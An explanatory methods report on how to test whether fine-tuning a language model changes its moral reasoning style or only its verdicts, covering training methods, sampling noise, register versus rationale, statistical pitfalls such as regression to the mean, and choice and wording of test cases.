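# Testing whether fine-tuning changes a model's reasoning style or only its decisions

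## Fine-tuning, verdicts and reasons

Fine-tuning is the further training of a working language model, usually on a much smaller body of text chosen for a purpose. Developers use it to teach a model a specialty, a tone or a set of rules, and some researchers have used it to train models on moral philosophy or collections of ethical judgments. Afterwards the model may answer certain moral questions differently. It may also have acquired a reasoning style, meaning a way of reaching and defending decisions that recurs across questions, including questions unlike the training texts. The claim that a model has acquired a reasoning style is stronger than the claim that its answers have changed, and harder to establish.

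In this report, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. It may well be a finished chatbot, although elsewhere "base model" often means a model with no chat training. The fine-tuned model is the same model after that fine-tuning. A case is one dilemma or question that a researcher puts to both models, and a verdict is the decision a model gives on it, such as yes or no.

### How developers train a model further

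A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights to make certain continuations more probable. The common training methods differ mainly in where those continuations come from.

To fine-tune on raw text, the developer trains the model on unedited books or essays, raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. A model fine-tuned this way on Kant's *Groundwork* is trained to continue Kant's text, which doesn't require any examples of dilemmas being posed and answered. Every token also counts equally in the sum that training maximises, so tokens that reflect Kant's phrasing count as much as those that carry his argument.

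Training on question-and-answer pairs uses the same loss as pretraining but counts only the tokens of the answer. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form. For pairs of a context x and a target y, training maximises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens of all the targets. Whoever writes the answers therefore decides what the model learns to produce. If they write only verdicts, the model has no examples of reasons to imitate, and any change in the reasons it gives is a side effect.

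A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with the better one marked. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method of training on such pairs, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the starting model gave them. The mark doesn't record why the annotator preferred an answer, so if the preferred answers also happen to be longer or sterner, the model can learn to write longer or sterner answers without learning the quality the annotator had in mind.

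In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own, a judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) applied this to moral argument in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and posed each under five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism. A small Gemma-4 model from Google wrote eight answers to every prompt. The same model then compared the answers in pairs for quality of argument, judging each pair in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons per prompt. This procedure can only select among things the model already sometimes writes, and it selects whatever the judge rates highly, which may be good arguments or ones that only sound good.

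All four methods can change every weight in the model or only a small add-on, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) because storing a full copy of a very large model for every task was too expensive. For a table of weights W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is small. Only A and B change in training. For a square table with 12,288 rows and r set to 4, that means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so the model begins training identical to the base model, and subtracting BA afterwards restores the base model. LoRA is still in ordinary use, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same reason for using it, the expense of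 adjusting every weight.

Adapters are useful for experiments on reasoning style because one base model can carry many of them, each trained on different texts. A small adapter's effect on behaviour need not be simple or uniform. The term it adds to the computation, BAx, depends on the input x, so even a very small adapter can change some answers and leave others alone.

### Sampled answers and written reasoning

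A model can give different verdicts on the same case because it picks each token at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities, and a different early token can lead to a different verdict. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the selection is weighted towards likely tokens; at zero, the model always picks the most likely one. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran their evaluations at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, those outside the top 95 per cent of probability.

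If a model says yes to a case 70 per cent of the time, two single answers will disagree in 42 per cent of attempts (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A researcher who asks once before fine-tuning and once after would therefore count many changed verdicts on such cases even if the training had done nothing. Before-and-after comparisons should instead use the share of yes answers over many draws.

In many real cases the variation is smaller but still present, and reasons seem to vary more than verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five commercial models 100 moral scenarios, three times in each setting, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and the ethical framework behind it. Depending on the model and setting, the judgment varied across the three draws on 0 to 7 of the scenarios, and the named framework varied on 4 to 22. Some of that gap arises because the models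 had two judgments to choose from but six frameworks.

The way a scenario is presented also affects a model's verdict. In tests by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, reversing the order of the two options flipped the base model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of the more ambiguous scenarios. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retelling a case from another perspective flipped more than a fifth of verdicts. Madur, by contrast, found that every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. However, ten pairs is a very small sample, and a paraphrase that preserves the meaning is a milder test than a change of narrator.

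Many models also reason through a case step by step before they answer, often in a separate thinking block that the user need not see. This chain of reasoning can influence the verdict, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, but it can also have no effect. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, cite earlier findings that such chains often rationalise an answer after the fact. Training may also have directly targeted only the thinking block or only the visible answer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues deliberately applied the reward to the visible answer alone.

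Switching a model's thinking block on or off changes what it writes, even without any training. When Madur did this, the most common verdict changed on 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios and the most common framework label on 9 to 19 per cent. With three draws per setting, some of this change is surely noise. But researchers who tested the base model with the thinking block off and the fine-tuned model with it on could mistake the effect of that switch for an effect of the philosophical texts.

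### Register, rationale and verdict

Take a case about breaking a promise to prevent a larger harm. Nadia has promised her friend Tom to tell nobody that he has had two blackouts this month. Tom drives a school bus. Should she tell his employer? Suppose the base model usually answers like this:

"Yes. Tom could black out at the wheel with thirty children on board. That would be far worse than a broken promise."

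Here are three invented answers that a fine-tuned model might give instead. The first:

"She ought to speak. Set a friend's confidence in the scale against thirty young lives, and who could doubt which way it must tip?"

The verdict and the reason for it, a comparison of harms, are the same. Only the register (vocabulary, sentence form, tone and layout) has changed. This answer is not evidence that the model now reasons like a Victorian clergyman, though a reader who knows that the training texts were Victorian sermons may well feel that it does.

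The second:

"Yes, Nadia is free to speak. Tom had no right to ask for that promise, because nobody can bind a friend to hide a danger from the people it threatens."

The fine-tuned model gives the same verdict as the base model, in the same plain manner, but its rationale (the considerations it cites for the verdict) is new. The rationale is now that the promise isn't binding, rather than a weighing of the promise against the crash. Anyone who recorded only yes or no would mark this case as unchanged.

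The third:

"No. If Nadia tells, Tom will hide the next blackout from her as well and find other driving work. More people come to harm that way than if she keeps his trust and gets him to a doctor."

Now the verdict has flipped, but the rationale is still a comparison of harms and differs only in its estimate of what would happen. A researcher who recorded only verdicts would count this as the one real change among the three, although the way of reasoning is the same as the base model's.

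Real answers seldom separate so cleanly. Huang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a doctor could prevent harm by breaking confidentiality. In their example, one model might weigh consequences throughout, while another might begin with a duty, move on to character and finish with costs and benefits, and both would approve the disclosure. When they had models reason in four steps and a second model score each step, the leading ethical framework changed between more than half of all consecutive steps. However, the scorer divided 100 points among five frameworks, and the leading one averaged under 30, so a small shift in emphasis could change which framework led. It is therefore better to treat a rationale as a mixture of considerations than to give it a single label.

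Fine-tuning can also change a model's register a lot while changing little else. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw "must" and "should" become much more frequent during training and concluded that their model had acquired "a register, not an ethical doctrine".

The distinction matters because knowing how a model's reasoning changed helps predict its verdicts on new cases. Suppose Nadia has promised her cousin a lift to the airport, and a neighbour to whom she has promised nothing would gain slightly more from the lift. A model that decides by comparing outcomes should send her to the neighbour. A model that decides by whether the person who asked for the promise had a right to ask for it should send her to the cousin, because this promise hides no danger from anyone. The two models agreed about the bus driver, but their different reasons should lead to different verdicts here. Knowing only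 that training reversed a model's verdicts on cases 4, 17 and 31 doesn't help predict its verdict on case 101, unless those three cases have something in common.

Fine-tuning a model to give a new verdict sometimes changes very little else. *CounterMoral* (2026) describes attempts to alter individual moral judgments in language models. On its care-ethics items, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.68 out of 1 for producing the new judgment in the trained wording, but 0.22 when the action was reworded. LoRA scored 1.0 and 0.64 on the same two measures. A new verdict that does not reliably hold when the action is reworded is poor evidence that the model's outlook has changed.

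A stated reason predicts a model's new verdicts only if the model keeps applying it, and researchers have rarely checked whether it does. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 33 asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the justifications grounded the verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification has value only insofar as it expresses considerations that would bind equally in similar situations.

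### The statistical vocabulary

A model's answers vary from sample to sample, so the base and fine-tuned models will nearly always differ somewhat. Statistical tests estimate how likely a difference at least that large would be if fine-tuning had no effect.

The usual null hypothesis is that an effect is zero, for instance that the share of yes verdicts is the same before and after training. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value also doesn't identify which assumption failed, because reporting only the best of twenty analyses can produce one too. Since a study with few cases can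 miss a large effect, a large p-value doesn't show that nothing changed. These errors are common even among people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misreadings in every group.

A confidence interval gives a range of effect sizes instead of a single probability. Suppose the share of yes verdicts rose by 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 14. A test at the conventional 0.05 threshold would not reject any value inside that range. If researchers computed such intervals in many valid studies, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value, but this does not mean that any one interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing it. The interval is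 usually more useful than a single probability for judging whether a change is large or whether two changes are nearly equal.

A parametric test, such as the t-test for comparing averages, calculates its p-value by assuming a form of distribution, usually the normal bell curve. A distribution-free test makes no such assumption. One kind, the permutation test, compares the real result with the results obtained by reshuffling the labels on the data. *Permutation tests for experimental data* (Holt and Sullivan, 2023) gives the example of an economic experiment with seven market sessions, three under one condition and four under another. There are 35 ways to choose which three sessions carry the first label, and only two of them give a difference in average price at least as large as the real one, in either direction, so the p-value is 2/35, or 0.057. A t-test on the same data gives 0.025, but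 it relies on an assumption about the distribution that seven numbers can hardly confirm.

Base and fine-tuned models answer the same cases, so their scores come in pairs, and the reshuffling must keep those pairs intact. *How do my distributions differ?* (Calignano, Perugini and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for human participants, which is to swap the two condition labels only within each person. With models, the labels are swapped only within each case. Distribution-free tests still have assumptions, and Greenland and colleagues single out random sampling or randomisation as the ones that "non-parametric" methods share with other methods. Swapping labels separately for each case also assumes that the cases are independent. If a researcher enters thirty rewordings of the bus-driver dilemma as thirty cases, they are not independent, and the p-value will tend to be too small.

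## Stating the two claims so that data can separate them

Fine-tuning changed a model's decisions if the model's verdict changed on even one case, but it changed the model's reasoning style only if a change recurs across cases. To tell which of the two claims the data support, a researcher needs a score for every case before and after training.

For case i, let xᵢ be the base model's score, yᵢ the fine-tuned model's score and dᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ the change. Each case needs a verdict score and a rationale score from each model. The verdict score is the percentage of sampled answers that say yes. The rationale score is the weight, out of 100, that the model's reasons give to obligations (promises, rights, debts) as opposed to outcomes, averaged over the same answers. A verdict score can't stand in for a rationale score, because models' verdicts can agree with people's even when their reasons differ.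 *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the reasons that language models and human annotators gave for moral judgments, and found that the models cited promise-keeping far less often than people did and harm, respect and justice more often.

Four summaries of these scores are useful: the mean of d, the variance of d, the variance of y compared with that of x, and the slope of y on x. The slope is the steepness of the best-fitting straight line through the cases, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical, and equals the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. If the slope is 1, cases that were ten points apart before training are still ten points apart afterwards, on average. If it is 0, the base score does not help predict the fine-tuned score. Some researchers regress d on x instead, which gives the same slope minus 1.

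### Five patterns

The tables below use invented numbers. In the first, fine-tuning has produced a case-specific change:

| Rationale score | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (x) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned (y) | 20 | 55 | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| Change (d) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Two cases moved a long way and three didn't move. Perhaps cases 2 and 4 resemble passages in the training texts. Nothing here helps predict what happens on case 6.

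A verdict bias looks quite different:

| Score | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale, base | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Rationale, fine-tuned | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Yes verdicts, base (%) | 60 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Yes verdicts, fine-tuned (%) | 70 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 60 |

The fine-tuned model says yes more often on every case and gives the same reasons as before. This could happen if most of the training answers began with "yes". The change recurs across cases, but it isn't a change in reasoning style. Rewording the questions would show this, because the model would be more likely than before fine-tuning to say yes both to "Should Nadia tell the employer?" and to "Should Nadia keep quiet?"

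In a uniform shift of rationales, every case gives more weight to obligations by the same amount:

| Rationale score | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (x) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned (y) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Change (d) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A model's decisions can stay the same even when the reasons it gives change. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), the models' choices depended much more on the dilemma than on the stage of moral reasoning they expressed. For example, nearly all the answers favored breaking the rule in the trolley and promise dilemmas and following it in a dilemma about a doctor.

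This pattern is probably what most people mean by a new reasoning style. A change of register also produces it if the scoring method responds to wording. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) describes a false positive of this kind. After training a small model to check its work and admit uncertainty, Sadasivan first measured a 33.9-point gain in uncertainty-appropriate behaviour. The gain came from a difference between the prompts given to the judging model, which took learned hedging phrases as evidence of good calibration. With identical prompts, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the base model 12.39. The trained model had learned phrases like "let me reconsider", but when told that its first answer was wrong, it recovered in only 7.5 per cent of tests, against 10.5 per cent for the base model.

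Convergence means that cases which the base model treated differently now get the same treatment:

| Rationale score | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (x) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned (y) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Change (d) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

A model that applied one formula to everything would produce scores like these. That would be a reasoning style, though not necessarily a good one. If its answers discuss obligations equally whether or not anyone has made a promise, they leave out something relevant. In practice, convergence would usually be partial. If the fine-tuned scores were 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, the slope would be 0.5 and the variance would be a quarter of what it was.

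The last pattern is a changed rule, where the verdict depends on different features of the case than before. Showing it requires a table that includes the features of each case, which we can take from Nadia's promises in the previous section. The scores are the percentage of answers in favor of breaking her promise.

| Case | Serious harm at stake? | Right to ask for the promise? | Base (x) | Fine-tuned (y) | Change (d) |
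|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's blackouts at the wheel | Yes | No | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Cousin's lift, but a neighbour is badly hurt | Yes | Yes | 80 | 30 | −50 |
| Housemate secretly drinks the others' milk | No | No | 20 | 90 | +70 |
| Cousin's lift, but a neighbour would gain slightly more | No | Yes | 20 | 30 | +10 |

The base model's verdicts depend on the harm and not at all on whether anyone had a right to ask for the promise. After fine-tuning it is the other way round. (This particular rule gives terrible advice about the injured neighbour, which is one reason to want to detect it.)

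*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes fine-tuning language models on people's choices between two patients who both need a transplant. Afterwards the models chose the patient with fewer dependents less often, as people do. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), models rated how intentional a side effect was in 80 scenarios. People tend to call a side effect more intentional when it is bad (the Knobe effect), and in three small models this effect was larger after fine-tuning. Both findings concern choices or ratings, so the models' stated reasons could have changed with them or stayed the same.

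A changed rule and a case-specific change can both look like a scatter of large and small changes. Under a changed rule, though, the features of a case predict its change. Four cases are far too few to establish this, because with enough features to choose from, some rule will always fit four numbers. The rule has to predict the changes on cases that weren't used to find it.

### Why the mean change settles so little

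Here are the summaries for the tables above, with variances computed by dividing by the number of cases:

| Pattern and score | Mean of d | Variance of d | Variance of x | Variance of y | Slope of y on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific change, rationale | 10 | 150 | 200 | 350 | 1 |
| Verdict bias, verdict | 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Verdict bias, rationale | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Uniform shift, rationale | 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
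| Convergence, rationale | 10 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed rule, verdict | 10 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

Every pattern has a mean change of 10 on at least one score, so reporting only that the average rose by ten points rules out almost nothing, however small the p-value. If 90 of 100 cases didn't change and ten went from 0 to 100, the mean change would also be 10, and a paired t-test would give a p-value of about 0.001. A mean change of zero is no more informative. If the fine-tuned model in the promise example had said yes 80 and 20 per cent of the time instead of 90 and 30, the mean change would have been zero even though it used a completely different rule.

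The slope and the variances need to be read together. A slope of 1 fits both a uniform shift and the case-specific example, but the large variance of d distinguishes the second from the first. The slope in that example is exactly 1 only because the two altered cases sit symmetrically around the average. If fine-tuning had instead added 25 points to cases 1 and 2, the slope would have been 0.25 and the variance of y would have fallen from 200 to 50. That would have looked very much like convergence, though only two of the five cases had changed. It is always worth reading the individual changes before trusting any summary of them.

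A slope near 0 has a similar ambiguity, because it fits both full convergence and the changed rule. The variance of y separates the two, being zero in one and the same as before in the other. Economists know this problem from the study of whether poor regions catch up with rich ones. Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, give the relation, which in the present notation is:

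variance of y ≈ slope² × variance of x + variance of the fresh differences

The "fresh differences" are whatever moves individual cases away from the line. A slope between 0 and 1 shrinks the old spread, but new differences can add as much spread as was lost, or more. For example, Young and colleagues found that poorer American counties grew faster between 1970 and 1998, yet the standard deviation of log income per head across 3,058 counties rose from 0.2728 to 0.2887. The spread can shrink only if the slope is between −1 and 1, but a slope in that range doesn't guarantee it.

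Correlating the change with the base score is another common mistake. In the promise example that correlation is −0.71, but any two unrelated sets of scores with equal variance give the same value, because x is part of the definition of d. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, which is about whether stroke patients recover a fixed proportion of their lost movement. They recommend looking at the ratio of the two variances alongside the correlation between x and y.

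### How noise imitates convergence

A base score is an estimate from a limited number of sampled answers. Some cases score high partly by luck, and since that luck doesn't carry over to the fine-tuned model's answers, their scores tend to fall back. Cases with unluckily low scores tend to rise. This regression to the mean flattens the line on a plot of y against x, even if fine-tuning moved every case equally.

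Sampling error in x can pull the estimated slope far below the true one. In the verdict-bias table, the true yes percentages run from 30 to 70 and have a variance of 200. With ten sampled answers per case, sampling error adds about 230 to the variance of x. In a large set of such cases, the estimated slope would be about 200/(200 + 230), or 0.47, although the true slope is 1. With a hundred answers per case, it would be about 0.90. Noise in y makes the slope less precise but doesn't pull it towards 0.

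The error has a long history. Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, recounts how Horace Secrist grouped businesses by their size in the first year of his data and claimed that they were converging in size. Harold Hotelling replied in 1933 that the same firms would have seemed to diverge if Secrist had grouped them by size in the last year. Quah (1993), in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, showed that regressing growth on starting level can give a coefficient of either sign while the distribution of incomes stays the same. Trials of blood-pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked better in patients with very high pressure, but Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, report that this association disappeared under a suitable analysis.

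Blomqvist's method, one remedy that Chiolero and colleagues describe, amounts to dividing the slope of y on x by the share of the variance in x that isn't noise. In their simulations of children's growth, it recovered the true relationship on average when the estimate of the noise was accurate. Such an estimate is easy to get with a language model, because a researcher can sample the base model twice on every case and regress the second batch of scores on the first. Nothing has changed between the two batches, so any shortfall from a slope of 1 is due to noise.

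Hotelling preferred to check whether the variance among individual firms had fallen. This avoids regression to the mean, but Friedman, crediting Moses Abramovitz, notes that it assumes equal measurement error on both occasions. If a researcher drew ten answers per case from the base model and fifty from the fine-tuned one, the observed variance in the verdict-bias example would drop from about 430 to about 244 without any convergence. It is sensible to draw the same number of answers from each model and check that the scores are about equally noisy.

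The ends of a scale can also compress the spread of scores. Goldsmith and colleagues simulated patients who all improved by about the same large amount on a scale that stopped at 66, so those who started near the top had no room to show their full improvement. Yes percentages stop at 100, so an effect of 40 points would move cases at 50, 70 and 90 to 90, 100 and 100, which looks like convergence. Cases with base scores well away from both ends are less likely to mislead.

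### Some cases, most cases, all cases

The global null is the hypothesis that fine-tuning changed nothing on any case. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that it is in a sense easier to reject than the null hypothesis for any particular case, because the global null is false if the null for even one case is false. Rejecting it therefore shows only that something changed on at least one case, which supports the claim about decisions but gives very little support to the claim about style.

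In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) class the paired t-test and the signed-rank test, when applied across many datasets, among the methods for finding out whether two algorithms differ on at least one dataset. A researcher also can't simply count the cases with p-values below 0.05, because with 100 independent cases and no real change, about five would fall below that threshold by chance, and the probability of at least one false positive is 99.4 per cent.

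To support "most", the researcher has to reject a different null hypothesis, that fewer than u of the N cases changed. With 20 cases, "most" means at least 11, so u is 11. The researcher sets aside the ten smallest p-values and tests whether the remaining ten cases could all be unchanged. If the data rule that out, at least 11 cases must have changed. For "all", u equals N and only the largest p-value remains. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) notes that this p-value has to fall below the threshold. A single case with too few sampled answers can therefore block the conclusion.

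A change in reasoning style need not appear in all the rationales, because the model may already have given obligations full weight in some cases, and others may involve no obligations worth mentioning. A better target is something like "at least 15 of these 20 rationales moved towards obligations", with the number and the direction fixed in advance. Without a fixed direction, ten cases moving towards obligations and ten moving away from them would count as twenty changes. Meeting the target still doesn't show that the cases moved by similar amounts. The tests for that are described in "Testing whether the change runs the same way across cases".

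De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues come close to a "most" claim about register. Of the wording features they tracked, 86 per cent changed in the same direction under all five ethical frameworks, and only two reliably reversed. This is good evidence of a general change in how the model writes, but because they counted wording features, it can't show that most of the model's reasons changed.

### This model, new cases, or the corpus

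Researchers also have to decide which cases a result should cover. If they want to know only whether a fine-tuned model differs from its base model on a particular set of 20 cases, chance enters only through the sampling of answers, and drawing more answers per case will settle the question. But even with a thousand answers per case, they could not be sure whether the models differ on a case outside that set.

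To say what the model does on new cases, researchers need a sample of cases from a described population, such as everyday conflicts between a promise and another person's need, and they have to treat the cases as a sample in the analysis. Psychologists call the failure to do so the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In arithmetic, for example, an earlier study took 100 school maths problems, made 50 variants of each by altering names and numbers, and reported that 25 models did worse on the variants. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of those models, allowing each of the 100 problems its own difficulty and resampling whole problems instead of single answers. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the significance in half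 of those 8. New moral cases can also differ from the old ones in unintended ways, for instance if they are all longer or grimmer.

A claim about what training on this corpus tends to do is broader still, because another training run on the same texts with a different random seed might have produced a different model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish conclusions about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from conclusions about the procedure that made it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Their statistical method repeatedly resamples both the trained models and the test examples, so its uncertainty estimate accounts for variation in both. In before-and-after studies, it keeps each altered model paired with the model it started from. Applying this method to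 fine-tuning requires several training runs, which are covered in "Choosing comparison models and repeating the training".

The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues was carefully measured, but it can't support a claim of this kind on its own because they trained each configuration only once. They state that their confidence intervals reflect variation across dilemmas and test items, not across training runs. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) has a more suitable design, with 12 trained models tested on 12 held-out cases in which keeping a promise conflicts with helping a larger group. Before the experimental edit, all 12 models consistently kept the promise. The design gives 144 combinations of model and case, but treating them as 144 independent observations would badly overstate the evidence, since there are only 12 models and 12 cases. A claim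 about Kantian texts in general, rather than one collection of them, would need several collections.

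## Choosing cases and scoring reasons apart from verdicts

The comparisons in the previous section need a verdict score and a rationale score for every case. The choice of cases, the wording of the questions and the scoring method can each shift those scores in ways that look like an effect of fine-tuning.

### Which cases to include

To test for a reasoning style, researchers need cases from several domains, including some far from anything in the training texts. For a model trained on Kant's ethics, cases about lies and promises are near, because Kant discusses both. A dispute over the last hospital bed is further away, and a quarrel about noise in a shared flat is further still. If the model's reasons change only in the cases about lies and promises, it may just have learned what Kant wrote about them. Researchers should sort the cases into near and far before seeing any answers, for instance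 by searching the training texts for passages on the same subjects.

Famous dilemmas make poor test cases because the base model has probably seen the usual answers. Madur raises this problem about the 100 scenarios in the thinking-mode study, which include 15 trolley problems and many other textbook examples. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* partly avoids this problem by using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. All the posts date from January to March 2025, a period chosen to reduce the chance that the models under test had seen them, but newer models may well have.

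The mix of cases affects the scores too. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, posed 640 trolley problems to 85 language models. In each problem, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two people or groups, and the model chooses whom to save. Every model they compared gave more duty-based reasons when the groups were equal in size and more outcome-based reasons when they were not. The reasons were also much more outcome-based in choices between young and old than between men and women. Researchers should therefore report the change for each type of case, since a similar change in every type is better evidence that the reasoning style has changed than a large change in one.

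It also helps to include both cases where the base model is undecided and cases where its verdict is nearly fixed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, verdicts were about twice as likely to flip after an edit to the text if the model's answers had already varied a lot when it was asked repeatedly. Almost any treatment will look powerful on a set made up entirely of undecided cases. Settled cases leave the verdicts little room to change, but the reasons for them can still change.

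### Repeating and rewording the questions

If a model would answer yes to a case half the time, an estimate from 20 sampled answers will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and one from 100 answers by about 5. But sampling more answers to the same question doesn't correct for any bias that comes from the question being unusual.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, retested a claim that OpenAI's reasoning models give more utilitarian answers than its other models. The original study's prompt named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer. Himmelreich gave this prompt and three variants to four models, 100 times each. One variant reversed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", another described the scenario in full, and the third asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. He did the same for the footbridge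 dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone into its path.

| Model and dilemma | Original | Reversed order | Full description | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lever | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini, lever | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |

Himmelreich puts the large effects at 69 to 100 percentage points in the share of yes answers, and the largest changes from the original prompt in his tables run from 69 to 86. These changes all came from describing the scenario or asking about permissibility. Reversing the order never moved the share of yes answers by more than 12 points, although it cut o3-mini's refusals on the footbridge from 86 to 52 per cent. Himmelreich treats the variants as equivalent, but someone could consistently answer yes to "Is it permissible?"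 and no to "Should I?", or the reverse. Some of the 85-point change in GPT-4o-mini's footbridge answers may therefore be reasonable. But the same model also answered yes in the lever case when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its yes answers may not mean much.

Refusals should be scored separately from yes and no answers. On the original lever prompt, GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time and no 17 per cent, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. Excluding the refusals and unclear answers would raise the yes rate to 45 per cent. Further training often changes how readily a model refuses, and a model that stopped refusing this prompt could go from 14 per cent yes to nearly 100 without any change in its judgement about pulling the lever. Samway and colleagues repeated the prompt up to ten times when a model refused or broke the required format. This gives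 complete data, but if a model refuses often, the scored answers may not be typical of its responses.

The timing of queries can also affect the results. GPT-4o answered yes to the original lever prompt 30 per cent of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent of the time nine days later, with the same model version. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters. Researchers who use a company's servers should alternate queries between the base and fine-tuned models rather than finish testing one before starting the other. Running both models on their own machines avoids most of the problem.

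How a model is asked for a verdict can affect the verdict more than small changes to the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, minor edits to the story flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8 per cent, and moving the instructions into the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) flipped 22.5 per cent.

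A workable design is to write each case in two wordings, present each wording with the options in two orders, and sample 25 answers per version from each model. The average over the four versions is the score for the case, and the separate scores show whether the change between models depends on a single version. Someone should also check that the rewording preserves the moral conflict. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, two reviewers read 100 altered dilemmas and agreed that all kept the original conflict.

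### Scoring reasons by ethical theory

One way to score a rationale is by the ethical theory it belongs to. Samway and colleagues read about 100 answers and then listed 16 rationales. Eight fall under consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and include saving the most lives and saving the person with the most dependents. The other eight fall under deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and include treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable, obeying the law and choosing at random. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the rationales in each answer's reasoning and rank them by relevance.

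The rationale score is the consequentialist share of the reasons minus the deontological share, with more weight on reasons listed first. It runs from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist). The verdict score, which the researchers call utility, covers only the problems with unequal groups and runs from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger).

The order of reasoning and deciding affected both scores. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the average rationale score was 0.05 and utility was 0.79. When it asked for the decision first and an explanation afterwards, the rationale score was 0.23 and utility was 0.64. Samway and colleagues conclude that models reason mostly from duty and then explain themselves by outcomes, but a score of 0.05 is close to an even split and leans slightly toward outcomes. The reasoning and the explanations also came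 from separate prompts, often with different decisions, so they don't show a model reasoning one way and then explaining the same decision another way. Either prompt is reasonable, but a before-and-after study has to use the same one on the model before and after fine-tuning.

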